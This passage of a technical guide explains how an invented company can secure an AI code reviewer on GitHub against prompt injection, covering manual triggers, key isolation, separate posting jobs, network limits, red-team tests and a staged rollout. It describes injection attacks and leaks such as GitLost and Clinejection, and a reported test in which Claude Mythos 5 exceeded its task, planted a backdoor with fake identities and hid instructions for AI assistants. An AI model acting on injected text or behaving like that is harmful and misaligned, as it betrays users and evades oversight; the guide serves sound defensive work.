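| Results from conventional scanners only | Almost none, if the workflow passes only fixed fields | The model finds nothing that the scanners missed |

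Stripping hidden text should be standard. Anthropic's Claude Code action removes invisible characters, hidden comments and text hidden in several other places, though Anthropic warns in the action's documentation that people may find new hiding places. A workflow should also show the engineer what it removed, because hidden text in a bug fix is a reason to look harder at the rest of the change.

Another setting in Anthropic's action limits the comments the model reads to those from named people. This removes the easiest way for a stranger to reach the model. The model may then raise a point the author has already answered, which wastes a few minutes.

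Withholding the description weakens the review more. If an outsider deliberately changes the library to round prices down instead of up, the description explains why. Without it, the model may report the change as a bug. The model also can't detect that a change described as a spelling correction alters how the library checks passwords. An engineer can restore much of the missing context by summarizing the purpose of the change in a sentence, in their own words.

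In the most restrictive arrangement, the model never sees the code. Conventional scanners use fixed rules to search the change for known patterns, and the model explains and ranks their findings. The workflow should pass on only the rule's identifier, the severity and the line number, because a scanner's full message may quote the stranger's code. It should also ignore any markers in the code that would make the scanner skip a line. The model could then explain known types of flaw, but it would miss ordinary mistakes, such as an error in a date calculation, that the engineers wanted it to catch.

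Nobody seems to have measured how much these restrictions reduce review quality. Joanna Reid could get a rough estimate by rerunning the 50 pull requests she has already labelled, without their descriptions, before she deletes the model key on 13 April. At Cloudflare's average of $1.19 a review, that would cost about $60. With only 20 defects in the comparison, a fall from 10 found to 9 could easily be chance, but a fall to 5 would be a good reason to keep the descriptions. These pull requests come from colleagues, whose descriptions may be more accurate than strangers'.

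Filtering is well worth doing as long as nothing else depends on it. A filter can't reliably distinguish hostile instructions from ordinary code comments, and the false value in CodeAnt's test contained no instruction. Wiz concludes that no complete defence against prompt injection exists and advises teams to assume that an attacker who controls the input will eventually succeed.

Repeated attempts make an imperfect filter much weaker. If a filter stopped 95 per cent of hostile texts and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one through. A gate that requires an engineer to start every run limits the number of attempts. The attacker would have to fool an engineer 20 times, and most people would become suspicious well before then.

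### Settings for the public library

The invented company should let its reviewer read outsiders' changes only through a workflow that an engineer starts by hand.

| Setting | Public library |
|---|---|
| Who can start a review | Engineers with write access, one run at a time |
| Events that can start it | The manual trigger only, with no comments, labels or new pull requests |
| Bots and outside users | None |
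| Code under review | The full commit ID that the engineer enters |
| Title and description | Saved with the commit ID for the record, but withheld from the model |
| Purpose of the change | One or two sentences in the engineer's own words |
| Comments, commit messages and images | Withheld |
| Review rules and configuration | Default branch only |
| Hidden text in the code | Shown to the engineer before the run |

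The company also uses GitHub's rules to limit the manual trigger to its engineers and leaves `pull_request_target` blocked. If someone later edits the workflow file carelessly, strangers still can't start a run.

Suppose an outsider proposes a faster way for the library to read large files. An engineer looks through the diff, including the code comments, and copies the commit ID, then writes that the change should reduce memory use without altering the results and starts the review. If the author pushes another commit while the model is working, the review still covers the earlier version and is labeled that way. The engineer has to look at the new commit before requesting another review.

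The model never receives the description, so the engineer doesn't have to search its raw text for hidden instructions and needs to approve only the commit and their own sentences. The company still saves the title and description in case it has to investigate a problem. If it later decides that the model needs them, it can pass on the saved copy, but an engineer will then have to read that copy in raw form before every run.

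The engineers' own changes to the library go through the same workflow. The engineers lose automatic reviews, but the company has only one set of settings to check. Looking through a diff and writing the summary might take three minutes per pull request, or 10 hours for all 200 in 90 days. If the engineers are too busy, they can skip the AI review for some changes, since one of them has to read every change before merging it anyway.

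## Limiting what the reviewer can reach and do

Since some hostile text will get past the gates and filters, the company should assume that an attacker will sometimes control everything the library's reviewer writes and every tool it uses. The damage then depends on what the reviewer can reach. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which describes the security design of its Agentic Workflows framework, starts from the same assumption.

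### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick way to check a design. Until somebody finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

Meta's example is an email assistant that reads spam, can see the whole inbox and can send messages. A hostile email could make it forward private messages to a stranger. The theft fails if the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders, has no private mail to reveal, or needs a person's approval before it writes to someone new. If a task requires all three properties, Meta says the agent shouldn't work without supervision. Microsoft recommends a stricter version of this rule for GitHub workflows, with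 no exception for supervised agents.

A reviewer that reads strangers' code always takes untrusted input. It also communicates externally, because anyone can read its comments on a public pull request. This is still true if another program posts the comments. It is true even if nothing is posted, because anyone signed in to GitHub can read the workflow logs of a public repository. The company therefore has to remove the reviewer's access to anything sensitive, which here means the credentials, since the library's code is already public.

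In the private service, the reviewer has to read confidential code, and an engineer may paste in a stranger's text, so the company has to restrict the reviewer's communication instead. Only engineers can read the comments there, but an agent with open internet access could still send the code elsewhere. The pilot's reviewer should be able to connect only to the model vendor.

Meta notes that the rule covers only the most serious results of prompt injection. It doesn't stop an agent from giving false information, such as reporting that a dangerous change has no problems, so an engineer still needs to approve changes.

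### Separate jobs for reading and posting

In the sample workflow in the README for OpenAI's action, the job that runs the model can only read the repository, and a separate job has permission to post the result. The invented company could build on this as follows:

1. An engineer starts the run and enters the pull request's number, the commit ID and the purpose of the change.
2. GitHub creates a temporary machine for the review job, with a token that can read the library but change nothing.
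3. An ordinary program saves the stranger's change as a text file, without running any of it.
4. The agent reads that file and the trusted copy of the library, then returns its findings in a fixed format.
5. GitHub deletes the machine and creates another for the posting job, which can write comments but contains no language model.
6. A short program checks the findings, discards any that break the rules and posts the rest.

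In the shortened example configuration below, `FULL_COMMIT_ID` stands for the exact version of each action that the company has checked. The configuration uses commit IDs instead of version labels because an action's owner can move a label to different code.

```yaml
on:
  workflow_dispatch:              # an engineer starts every run by hand
    inputs:
      pr: { required: true }
      commit: { required: true }  # the full commit ID the engineer read
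      purpose: { required: true } # the engineer's own words

permissions: {}                   # jobs get only what they list below

jobs:
  review:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest        # a fresh machine, deleted after the job
    timeout-minutes: 20
    permissions:
      contents: read              # read this repository, change nothing
    outputs:
      findings: ${{ steps.codex.outputs.final-message }}
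    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@FULL_COMMIT_ID
        with:
          ref: main               # trusted code and review rules
          fetch-depth: 0
          persist-credentials: false  # leave no token on the machine
      - env:
          COMMIT: ${{ inputs.commit }}
        run: |                    # save the change as text, run none of it
          git fetch origin "$COMMIT"
          git diff "HEAD...$COMMIT" > change.diff
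      - id: codex                 # the agent runs last
        uses: openai/codex-action@FULL_COMMIT_ID
        with:
          openai-api-key: ${{ secrets.LIBRARY_REVIEW_KEY }}
          safety-strategy: drop-sudo  # no administrator rights
          sandbox: read-only
          output-schema-file: .github/review/findings.json
          prompt: |
            Follow .github/review/rules.md and review change.diff.
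            Purpose of the change: ${{ inputs.purpose }}

  post:
    needs: review
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest        # a second fresh machine, with no model
    permissions:
      contents: read
      pull-requests: write
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@FULL_COMMIT_ID
        with: { ref: main, persist-credentials: false }
      - env:
          FINDINGS: ${{ needs.review.outputs.findings }}
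          PR: ${{ inputs.pr }}
          COMMIT: ${{ inputs.commit }}
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
        run: python .github/review/check_and_post.py
```

The posting job needs its own machine because a hijacked agent may have tampered with the machine it ran on. OpenAI warns in *Security* that the agent could leave programs running after it exits, or overwrite code that a later step executes. If that step held the token for posting comments, the attacker would have it too.

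The posting job still handles text that an attacker may have written. It is safe only if its program treats that text as data, so the configuration passes the findings through a variable and never pastes them into a command.

GitHub has no permission that covers comments alone. The `pull-requests: write` permission also lets a job edit a pull request's title or close it, and a repository setting can let workflows approve pull requests. The company should leave that setting off and give the write permission only to the posting job. The sample in OpenAI's newer documentation gives the write permission to the job that runs the agent, even though another job posts the comment, so a team that copies the sample should move the permission to the posting job.

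### Keeping the model key away from the agent

The review job still needs a key to pay for the model. The simplest way to protect the key is not to use an agent. An ordinary program sends the diff to the model and receives text back, and the model has no tools for reading files or running commands. Hostile text can still distort the review, but it can't reveal the key, because the key never enters the prompt and the model has no tool to find it. This makes the review weaker. In the date correction from the first section, a model without tools couldn't look up the other places that call the changed function.

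If the model needs tools, another program can hold the key. OpenAI's action starts a proxy, a program that adds the key to the agent's requests and forwards them to OpenAI. According to *codex-responses-api-proxy*, it forwards only one type of request and rejects everything else. The proxy runs under a more privileged user account so that the agent can't inspect it.

This protection fails if the agent can become an administrator, which any program on a standard GitHub machine can do without a password. Linux presents much of the machine's memory as files, which an administrator can read. OpenAI says developers are often surprised that an agent with read-only access and no network could still obtain the key this way. The action's default setting, `drop-sudo`, therefore removes administrator rights before the agent starts and doesn't restore them during that job. Windows runners have no equivalent,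 so the company should use Linux.

GitHub Agentic Workflows goes further and puts the agent and the key in separate containers, which are isolated environments on the same machine. The agent can read most of the machine's files but not change them, and it sees empty folders in place of the parts it doesn't need.

Microsoft research published in June 2026 found a gap in this kind of isolation. Anthropic's Claude Code action could run shell commands in a sandbox (a restricted environment) with secrets removed first. But the agent's file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, in a process that still held the model key, so injected text could make the agent read the key. In Microsoft's test, the model's refusal to reveal credentials failed, and GitHub's scanner, which hides keys in known formats, missed an altered key.

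Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it six days later by blocking the tool from reading sensitive system files. This fix works as long as Anthropic has found all of those files. Keeping the key out of the agent's process is safer. A team comparing products should ask whether each product isolates every tool or only the one that runs commands.

An attacker can misuse a key without ever seeing it. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns that its proxy doesn't check which program inside the agent's container is making a request, so an attacker who controls the container can use the key to run up charges. Microsoft advises using a separate key for each workflow and setting alerts for sudden increases in traffic or requests from unfamiliar addresses. With a separate key, the company can revoke the library reviewer's access without stopping anything else.

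Some services can issue a key that is of little use if stolen. In its guidance for agents that run commands on a customer's own machines, OpenAI describes a key that can connect a machine to the service but can't authorise anything else. The application's main key stays elsewhere. This doesn't apply to the configuration above, but a team should use such a key where its vendor offers one.

### Access to one repository

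GitHub's workflow token gives access only to the repository where the workflow runs. GitLost, the leak that Noma Security disclosed in July 2026, happened because the agent had a second credential with wider access.

Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that read newly assigned issues, could also read other repositories in the organisation, and posted a public comment in reply. mcp.directory's *GitLost*, which examined the public test files, reports that the workflow's declared permissions were read-only and covered a single repository. The wider access came from a personal access token that the researchers had added. A separate job, not the agent, posted the comment. That job's checks allowed one comment but didn't test whether its text came from a private repository.

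A workflow can therefore leak even if it separates reading from posting. This one had untrusted input, private data and a way to publish, and separating the jobs removed none of them. GitHub also had guardrails that should have stopped the leak, but a small change in wording got past them.

Several developers objected that this was the researchers' own mistake, and Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) also calls the workflow misconfigured. They have a point, because according to GitHub's documentation an agent can read other repositories only if the team supplies a token for them. But one token for the whole organisation is convenient, and a person who checked only the workflow's list of permissions would have missed that token. The check has to include every secret the workflow uses and what each one gives access to.

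Noma proposed a warning in the documentation instead of a code fix, and GitHub had not added the warning when The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* covered the disclosure. Willison had already described the same combination in another GitHub tool for AI agents in May 2025. GitHub has since added isolated environments that should prevent leaks in workflows spanning several repositories, according to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026). The invented company doesn't need them, because it can set the boundary by giving the library's reviewer only two credentials, the workflow token and the model key.

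### Publishing tokens and shared caches

Cline lost control of a release of its AI coding tool in February 2026, even though the AI workflow that sorted new issues had no publishing token. Cline's *Post-mortem* explains that anyone could start the workflow and that its agent could run shell commands, but the workflow's token could only read the code and write to issues.

The isolation failed at the cache, where GitHub keeps files from one run to speed up later ones. Cline's issue workflow shared a cache with its nightly release workflow, which held the publishing tokens. A hijacked agent could leave altered files there for the release workflow to load. Cline had separate tokens for its nightly test versions, but they offered little protection. Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan), who found the flaw, points out in *Clinejection* that the nightly tokens could also publish production releases.

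Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, received no useful reply and published the findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line tool. Cline didn't notice the mistake because a management page listed no active tokens. The next day, someone told Khan that they had credentials for Cline that still worked. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked them all.

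On 17 February, somebody used the remaining token to publish a version that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source program. The version was available for about eight hours and did little harm, although The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. An attacker could have used the same token to distribute malware.

Cline made three changes that the invented company should also make before its reviewer reads strangers' code. Cline's release workflows no longer use caches. They also no longer need a stored npm token, because npm accepts a release once GitHub has used a standard called OpenID Connect to confirm which workflow is publishing it. When Cline replaces a credential, it now checks that the old one no longer works.

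The company needs both of the first two changes. If there had been no stored token, nobody could have used a credential exposed at least eight days earlier to publish the February release. But an attacker who controls the release workflow while it runs can still publish, so the workflow must not load files that the reviewer could have altered. For the same reason, a company that supplies its own runners shouldn't put the reviewer on a machine that later builds a release.

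### Network access and spending

A reviewer only needs to connect to its model. A network allow-list enforces this by blocking a program's connections to any address not on the list.

GitHub Agentic Workflows sends the agent's traffic through a firewall with an allow-list and records each destination. In its strict mode, a workflow must state its network rules and can't use wildcards for whole groups of sites. OpenAI's agent has no network access in its default sandbox, so a team that wants it to build or test code must install the necessary packages first. The firewall is outside the agent's software and covers every tool, whereas a sandbox inside the software covers only the tools its developers connected to it, as in the flaw Microsoft found.

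The list should be short as well as fixed. If it includes a site where anyone can open an account and upload files, an attacker can receive stolen data there.

Spending needs a limit on each run and another on the account. GitHub Agentic Workflows stops a run at $10 by default, according to Rojas. At that limit, 200 reviews of the library could cost up to $2,000, compared with $238 at Cloudflare's average. GitHub suggests using the highest cost among recent runs as the limit. If the most expensive of the last five reviews cost $2.40, that limit would cap 200 reviews at $480.

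GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) warns that budgets for individual users don't apply when the organisation pays for the runs, so the organisation has to set its own. OpenAI's action has no spending limit for a single run, so the company would rely on the 20-minute time limit in its configuration and a monthly limit on its OpenAI account. It should check that reaching the monthly limit stops requests, because some limits only trigger a warning.

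The earlier expected-loss calculation assumed that hardening would cut the cost of a successful attack on the library from $50,000 to $500. That is realistic only if the attacker can't reach the publishing process and can't spend much. A monthly limit of $150 on the model key would leave $350 of the $500 for the engineers' time to revoke the key and clean up.

### Checking the findings before posting them

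OpenAI's samples post whatever the model wrote, but its action accepts a schema that describes the fields the answer must contain. The invented company's schema requires a file name, a line number, a severity from a fixed list and a message of up to 500 characters. The schema shapes what the model returns, but the posting job has to check the output against it again because an attacker who controls the review job could replace that output.

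The posting program first confirms that the commit belongs to the pull request, then gets its own copy of the diff from GitHub. It accepts at most ten findings and discards any with missing or unexpected fields. It strips each message of links, images, HTML and mentions of other users. An image address can carry data to an outside server, and a link posted under the company's name could lead contributors to a malicious site.

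The program should also remove commands addressed to other software. Many projects have bots that respond to comments, such as CodeRabbit, which has an approval command. If the AI reviewer's account has the right permissions, a hijacked review could trigger one of these bots. GitHub reduces this risk by preventing comments posted with the workflow token from starting most workflows, but that rule doesn't cover hosted apps.

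Serge, Hugging Face's AI code reviewer, records which lines of the diff can receive a comment and discards any comment that points elsewhere. This catches invented locations but could also discard a good finding. In the date correction, the bug was in code that called the changed function, possibly in a file the author hadn't touched. The review rules should require the model to attach such a finding to the changed line that causes the problem and name the other file in the message.

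None of these checks makes it safe to leave a valuable secret in the review job. Ten messages of 500 characters give an attacker 5,000 characters, and a typical key is much shorter. A scanner can look for keys, but Microsoft got one past GitHub's scanner in a test by changing the key's form. A program also can't determine whether a well-formed finding is true, or whether an empty list means the code is sound.

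### Three designs compared

The three tools divide the work differently between the vendor and the project.

| | OpenAI's action | GitHub Agentic Workflows | Hugging Face's Serge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model key | Held by a proxy on the agent's machine | Held by a proxy in a separate container | Withheld from helper programs |
| Posting | A separate job, which the project has to write | Separate jobs, which the framework creates | Serge posts after its own checks |
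| Network | Blocked by the agent's default sandbox | Allow-list enforced by an outside firewall | The tool for fetching pages can reach only Hugging Face's site |
| Output checks | Optional schema, with no check in the sample | Limits on type and number, content filters and an AI scan | Comments must point to valid lines |
| Main task left to the team | Check the output and assign permissions correctly | Avoid extra tokens and unprotected jobs | Run a server if strangers contribute |

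Of the three frameworks, GitHub Agentic Workflows provides the most protection without extra work. Its agent job can only read, and the framework holds back proposed changes until the agent has finished. But InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these protections don't cover write permissions that a team grants directly or custom jobs that it adds, so a few lines of configuration could undo much of the protection.

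OpenAI's action suits the invented company because its engineers can read the whole workflow, about 60 lines, and the short checking program. They also have to maintain both. A team without anyone to do that would be better off with GitHub's framework and its default settings.

Serge's tools can open files only inside the copy of the repository under review, and helper programs that a project adds run without GitHub tokens or model keys. These restrictions are useful, but for projects with many forks, Hugging Face recommends running Serge as a GitHub app or web application instead of as a GitHub action. The project then has to replace a temporary runner, which disappears after each review, with a server that runs continuously, reads strangers' code, and holds the app's credentials and the model key.

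### Which controls come first

A control is essential for reviewing strangers' code if it would still work even if an attacker chose all of the model's output. The table lists these controls first, ordered roughly by how much loss they prevent.

| Control | Before strangers? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No publishing token, cloud key or private code within the agent's reach | Required | Prevents the largest losses, whatever the model does |
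| Releases that share no cache or runner with the reviewer and need no stored token | Required | Stops a hijacked review from reaching the library's users |
| A read-only token for one repository, with posting in a separate job | Required | Keeps the agent from changing code, approving changes or reading other projects |
| A separate model key outside the agent's reach, with a firm spending limit | Required | Makes theft harder and limits the bill if it happens |
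| No network access except to the model | Required if the agent has tools | Limits the damage if another boundary fails |
| A program that checks the format, removes links and commands, and can only comment | Required | Keeps the agent from using the project's account for anything else |
| Line number checks | Useful extra | Improve the review, but a hostile comment can point to a real line |
| A scan of the output for secrets | Useful extra | Misses keys in an altered form |
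| A second AI model that inspects the output | Useful extra | The same hostile text may mislead it |
| A small virtual machine around the agent | Useful extra on a fresh GitHub runner | Protects against flaws in container software, but GitHub already deletes the whole machine |
| Detailed logs of tool use and network traffic | Useful extra | Help an investigation but don't stop an attack |
| A stronger system prompt | Useful extra | Depends on the model to follow it |

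Some of these extras are worth having from the first day. Logging, for example, takes few resources, and without it the company may never learn how an attack worked. But extras can't make up for a missing essential control. A second AI model and a secret scanner wouldn't justify leaving the publishing token on the reviewer's machine.

The system prompt, which contains the project's standing instructions to the model, is the easiest control to improve and to overrate. An engineer can spend ten minutes adding a paragraph that tells the model to ignore instructions in the code under review, and then see it resist a few obvious attacks. But nothing outside the model enforces the prompt, and in Noma's test, one added word was enough to get past GitHub's guardrails. The company can verify that a read-only token can't change a file, but it can't verify that a prompt will hold against wording nobody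 has tried.

The company should still write good instructions for the reviewer. Microsoft recommends stating the reviewer's single task. Hugging Face also instructs Serge to report suspicious text in a diff as a finding, so that if the model notices an attack, the engineer learns about it before deciding whether to merge the change.

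## Testing the controls and opening the reviewer in stages

By 12 April, the pilot's reviewer may have read 200 pull requests in the private service without an incident. That would be poor evidence that the engineers can safely let it read strangers' changes to the library, because colleagues wrote those pull requests.

If each review had a 1.5 per cent chance of causing an incident, the chance of getting through 200 without one would be 0.985 to the power of 200, or about 5 per cent. The company can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1.5 per cent. The rule of three, a shortcut for when nothing has gone wrong, gives the same answer by dividing three by the number of trials. A rate just under that limit would still cause about three incidents in the next 200 reviews.

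The limit applies only to pull requests like those in the pilot, and only to incidents that somebody would have noticed. If 1 in 2,000 pull requests to the private service is hostile, as the company assumed earlier, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of the 200 was. The reviewer would then have faced no attacks, and reviews of harmless pull requests, however many, cannot show how often an attack works.

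Opening the library and waiting for attacks would be slow as well as risky. Even at the pessimistic rate of 1 in 50, 200 pull requests would include only about four hostile ones. If all four failed, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as 53 per cent. The company therefore has to run its own attacks in a place where they can do no harm.

### Testing permissions without relying on the model

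The engineers copy the library into a separate GitHub organisation, with the same workflows and settings. They make the copy public because some of GitHub's defaults differ for private repositories. Its only working credentials are the temporary workflow tokens and a model key with its own spending limit. The engineers replace all other credentials with dummy secrets, which look real but give no access and alert the company if anyone tries to use them.

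To test whether the reviewer can push code, it is better for the engineers to put an instruction to push in the copy's own review rules than to hide one in a pull request. If a hidden instruction had no effect, they wouldn't know whether GitHub had blocked the request or the model had ignored the text. If the agent declines to try even when its review rules include the instruction, the test is inconclusive, and an engineer has to repeat it with a script that runs under the same restrictions. The engineers also have to test each tool separately, because a sandbox may not cover all of them.

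| Control | Test in the copy | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start a run | An account without write access, a former engineer's account and an app that nobody installed try every event open to them | No review starts |
| Approved version | The author pushes a commit and edits the description after an engineer enters the commit ID | The model receives the approved commit and none of the description |
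| Review rules | A pull request rewrites the rules file | The agent uses the default branch's version |
| Tokens | The review job tries to push code and open another private repository, and both jobs try to approve a change | GitHub refuses every request |
| Secrets | The agent looks for the dummy secrets and the model key with each of its tools | It finds none, and none appears in the logs or output |
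| Network | The agent tries to reach a server that the company controls | The server records no connection |
| Releases | The review job tries to save altered files to a cache, and the release workflow then builds a test version | The test version contains none of them |
| Posting program | An engineer supplies findings with links, mentions, bot commands and missing fields | The program strips or discards each one |
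| Spending | Test reviews continue up to the limit | The vendor refuses further requests |
| Workflow files | A static check reads deliberately broken versions | It rejects every one |
| Model resistance | The reviewer reads 300 changes, each with a different harmless instruction | None of the instructions affects the findings |

Except for model resistance, these tests check facts about the configuration, such as whether a read-only token can push code. One failure is therefore enough to keep the reviewer closed to untrusted contributors. One pass is good evidence until somebody changes the configuration. The engineers can automate most of these tests and repeat them in minutes.

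For the secrets test, they should wait for an alert and also search the logs and output, because a secret can leak without anyone using it. The search should include altered forms of each secret.

A static check reads workflow files without running them. The company's version rejects a file that adds a trigger that strangers can set off, gives the review job write access or a second secret, refers to an action by a movable label, or pastes text from a pull request into a command. It runs whenever someone proposes a change to a workflow, and uses the rules on the default branch. It can't detect what a secret gives access to, so it would have missed the organisation-wide token behind the GitLost leak.

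### Estimating how often hostile text works

The company can only estimate how often the model resists injected instructions. To do this, the engineers place harmless instructions in code comments, file names, documentation and test data. Some ask the reviewer to include a nonsense word in its findings. Others ask it to ignore a planted bug, which is closer to what an attacker would want. The engineers run the reviewer on each change with a planted bug both with and without the instruction, because the model may miss the bug anyway.

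If none of 300 instructions works, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 per cent on the success rate. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. At Cloudflare's average price, the 300 reviews would cost about $360, plus the comparison runs. If none of 3,000 instructions worked, the limit would fall to about 0.1 per cent, but 100 attempts at that rate would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success.

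The 300 instructions must all be different. Running 30 instructions ten times each would also make 300 tests, but it would mostly provide evidence about those 30, and the limit for a new instruction would be nearer 10 per cent. Figures that VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 show why repeated attempts add less evidence. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. If attempts had been independent, 20 would almost always have been enough for one to succeed, but the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded was only 78.6 per cent. Attempts against the same target tend to succeed or fail together, so an average rate can hide some targets that are easy and others that are very hard.

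That clustering can make the 63 per cent too high for some attackers, but the figure is too low for those who rewrite the text after each failure, because their later attempts are more likely to work. They can also test privately, because the library's workflow and review rules are public. An attacker can copy both, run the same model with another key, and submit only the version that worked, so the company would see just one attempt. Requiring an engineer to start every run limits attempts on the real reviewer but does not prevent private testing.

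The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's general behaviour audits, in which awareness of being tested appeared to influence a choice in 43 per cent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5. cheema criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating how this awareness changes what the model does. Still, the copied library should look like the real one, with ordinary names and a realistic history. The permission tests don't have this problem, because GitHub refuses a forbidden request whether or not the model recognises the test.

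### Results in the laboratories' system cards

A system card describes a new AI model and the tests its developer ran on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 both give results on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. The benchmark replays about 1,800 attacks, based on ones that people wrote for public competitions, against agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. The attacks' estimated success rate within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5 per cent against GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Against Fable 5.1 it was 1.0 per cent overall and 0.3 per cent in coding. The companies' test conditions differed, so this is only a rough comparison.

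Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and its results support this. It also tested its models with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which learns from failed attempts. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it against newer models with 200 attempts per scenario. It later trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks, and repeated the test. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with the models' extended reasoning on.

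| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Both tests used the same scenarios, but the stronger attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 from under 3 per cent to over 90. A team that had picked Opus 5 over Fable 5 on the earlier results would have picked the model that was weaker against the stronger attacker. Probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, helped a great deal, but even with them, at least one attempt succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

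Reassuring results can go out of date quickly. In February, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding test, according to VentureBeat. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with different safeguards, and by September the stronger attacker had beaten Fable 5 in all 40 coding scenarios.

These percentages don't measure the chance that the library's reviewer will cause an incident. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes the same point about OpenAI's internal tests, in which attacks hidden in the material an agent reads succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that the rate fell to 0.21 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would still have a 19 per cent chance of succeeding at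 least once. If the reviewer has no secrets or write access, though, a successful attack might do nothing worse than produce a false comment.

Anthropic calls its stronger test highly permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the deployment they are attacking and risk being caught if they keep trying. That objection is fair for the private service but much weaker for the library, where strangers can read the configuration and practise on a copy.

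The engineers should record which model answered each test, because a safety filter may send some requests to a different model. In the Fable 5.1 tests, when a filter judged that a request might involve a cyberattack, it sent the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64 per cent of requests in the stronger test, and every successful attack came through the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Fable 5.1 may be less resistant than this result suggests, since the filter could have diverted the most dangerous attacks. A code reviewer may set off such a filter too, because the code it reads often deals with passwords, permissions and security flaws.

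Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The new model card has a section on prompt injection, which Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) also covers. A team choosing a model should start with the newest card and give most weight to tests with attackers that adapt.

### Four stages and what each requires

The company can let the reviewer read more people's work in four stages. The person responsible for the library's releases decides whether to enter each stage after the first.

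| Stage | How a review starts | Conditions for entering |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trusted contributors to the private service | Automatically | The head of engineering has accepted the pilot's risks, and the job can reach no secret except the model key |
| 2. Outside changes to the library, after a maintainer's approval | An engineer starts it by hand | Every permission test has passed in the copy, and releases need no stored token |
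| 3. Returning contributors | Automatically, for listed accounts | Stage 2 has run for 90 days with no failed control, the new workflow has passed every test, and none of the 300 marker instructions worked |
| 4. Everyone | Automatically, for any account | Stage 3 has run for 90 days with no failed control, an outside tester who adapted their attacks has failed to get past any permission limit, and each account has a limit on runs |

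The 90 days give the engineers time to learn whether the logs are readable and the extra work is bearable. Like the pilot, and for the same reason, they don't show that the reviewer can resist attacks.

If a marker instruction works, the company can still enter stage 2, because at that stage an engineer starts each run and reads each change before merging it, and the permission limits hold even when the model follows hostile text. But the company should assume the measured success rate instead of 1 per cent, and stay at stage 2 until a new set of 300 instructions produces no successes. Retesting with the old set would mainly show that someone had fixed those particular cases.

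Stage 3 is a bigger step than it looks. The manual workflow can't support it, so the company would have to enable an automatic trigger that makes the model key available for changes from forks. No engineer would look through the diff or write a sentence about its purpose before the run, so the company would be relying on the contributor's history instead.

That history is getting easier to fake. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 tried to put a back door into an open-source project. The model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off. It went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that it used fake identities to submit its malicious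 code. According to the vendor Hyrax (2026), it also posted bug reports with hidden instructions aimed at AI coding assistants. A program that can do this could also submit several small, useful fixes, then wait before submitting malicious code.

The company should therefore list only people it knows through more than their merged changes, such as someone an engineer has worked with on a call or at a conference. It records each person's permanent GitHub account number rather than their username. Hyrax suggests checking whether accounts that vouch for one another are all new and have little other activity, which can expose a crude group of fake accounts. None of this helps if someone steals a listed account, so stage 3 needs the same permission limits as stage 4. The list mainly reduces the number of people who can attempt an attack.

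### What to watch and when to stop

For each run, the company records who or what started it, the commit ID, the model that answered, the tools and files the agent used, any blocked connections, the cost, and every finding that the posting program discarded. These records are needed because an agent can follow a hidden instruction and then write a review that looks normal. The detailed records belong in private storage, not in the library's public workflow logs.

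Joanna Reid, who ran the pilot, spends 15 minutes a week checking these records. She compares the list of runs with the engineers' requests and reads the discarded findings, which may be the earliest sign that someone is experimenting. Everyone gets an immediate alert if a connection is blocked, a day's spending reaches twice the usual level, or a dummy secret is used. One dummy secret stays on the live review machine for this purpose.

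The engineers switch the reviewer off at once if:

- somebody uses a dummy secret, or a real key appears in a log or comment
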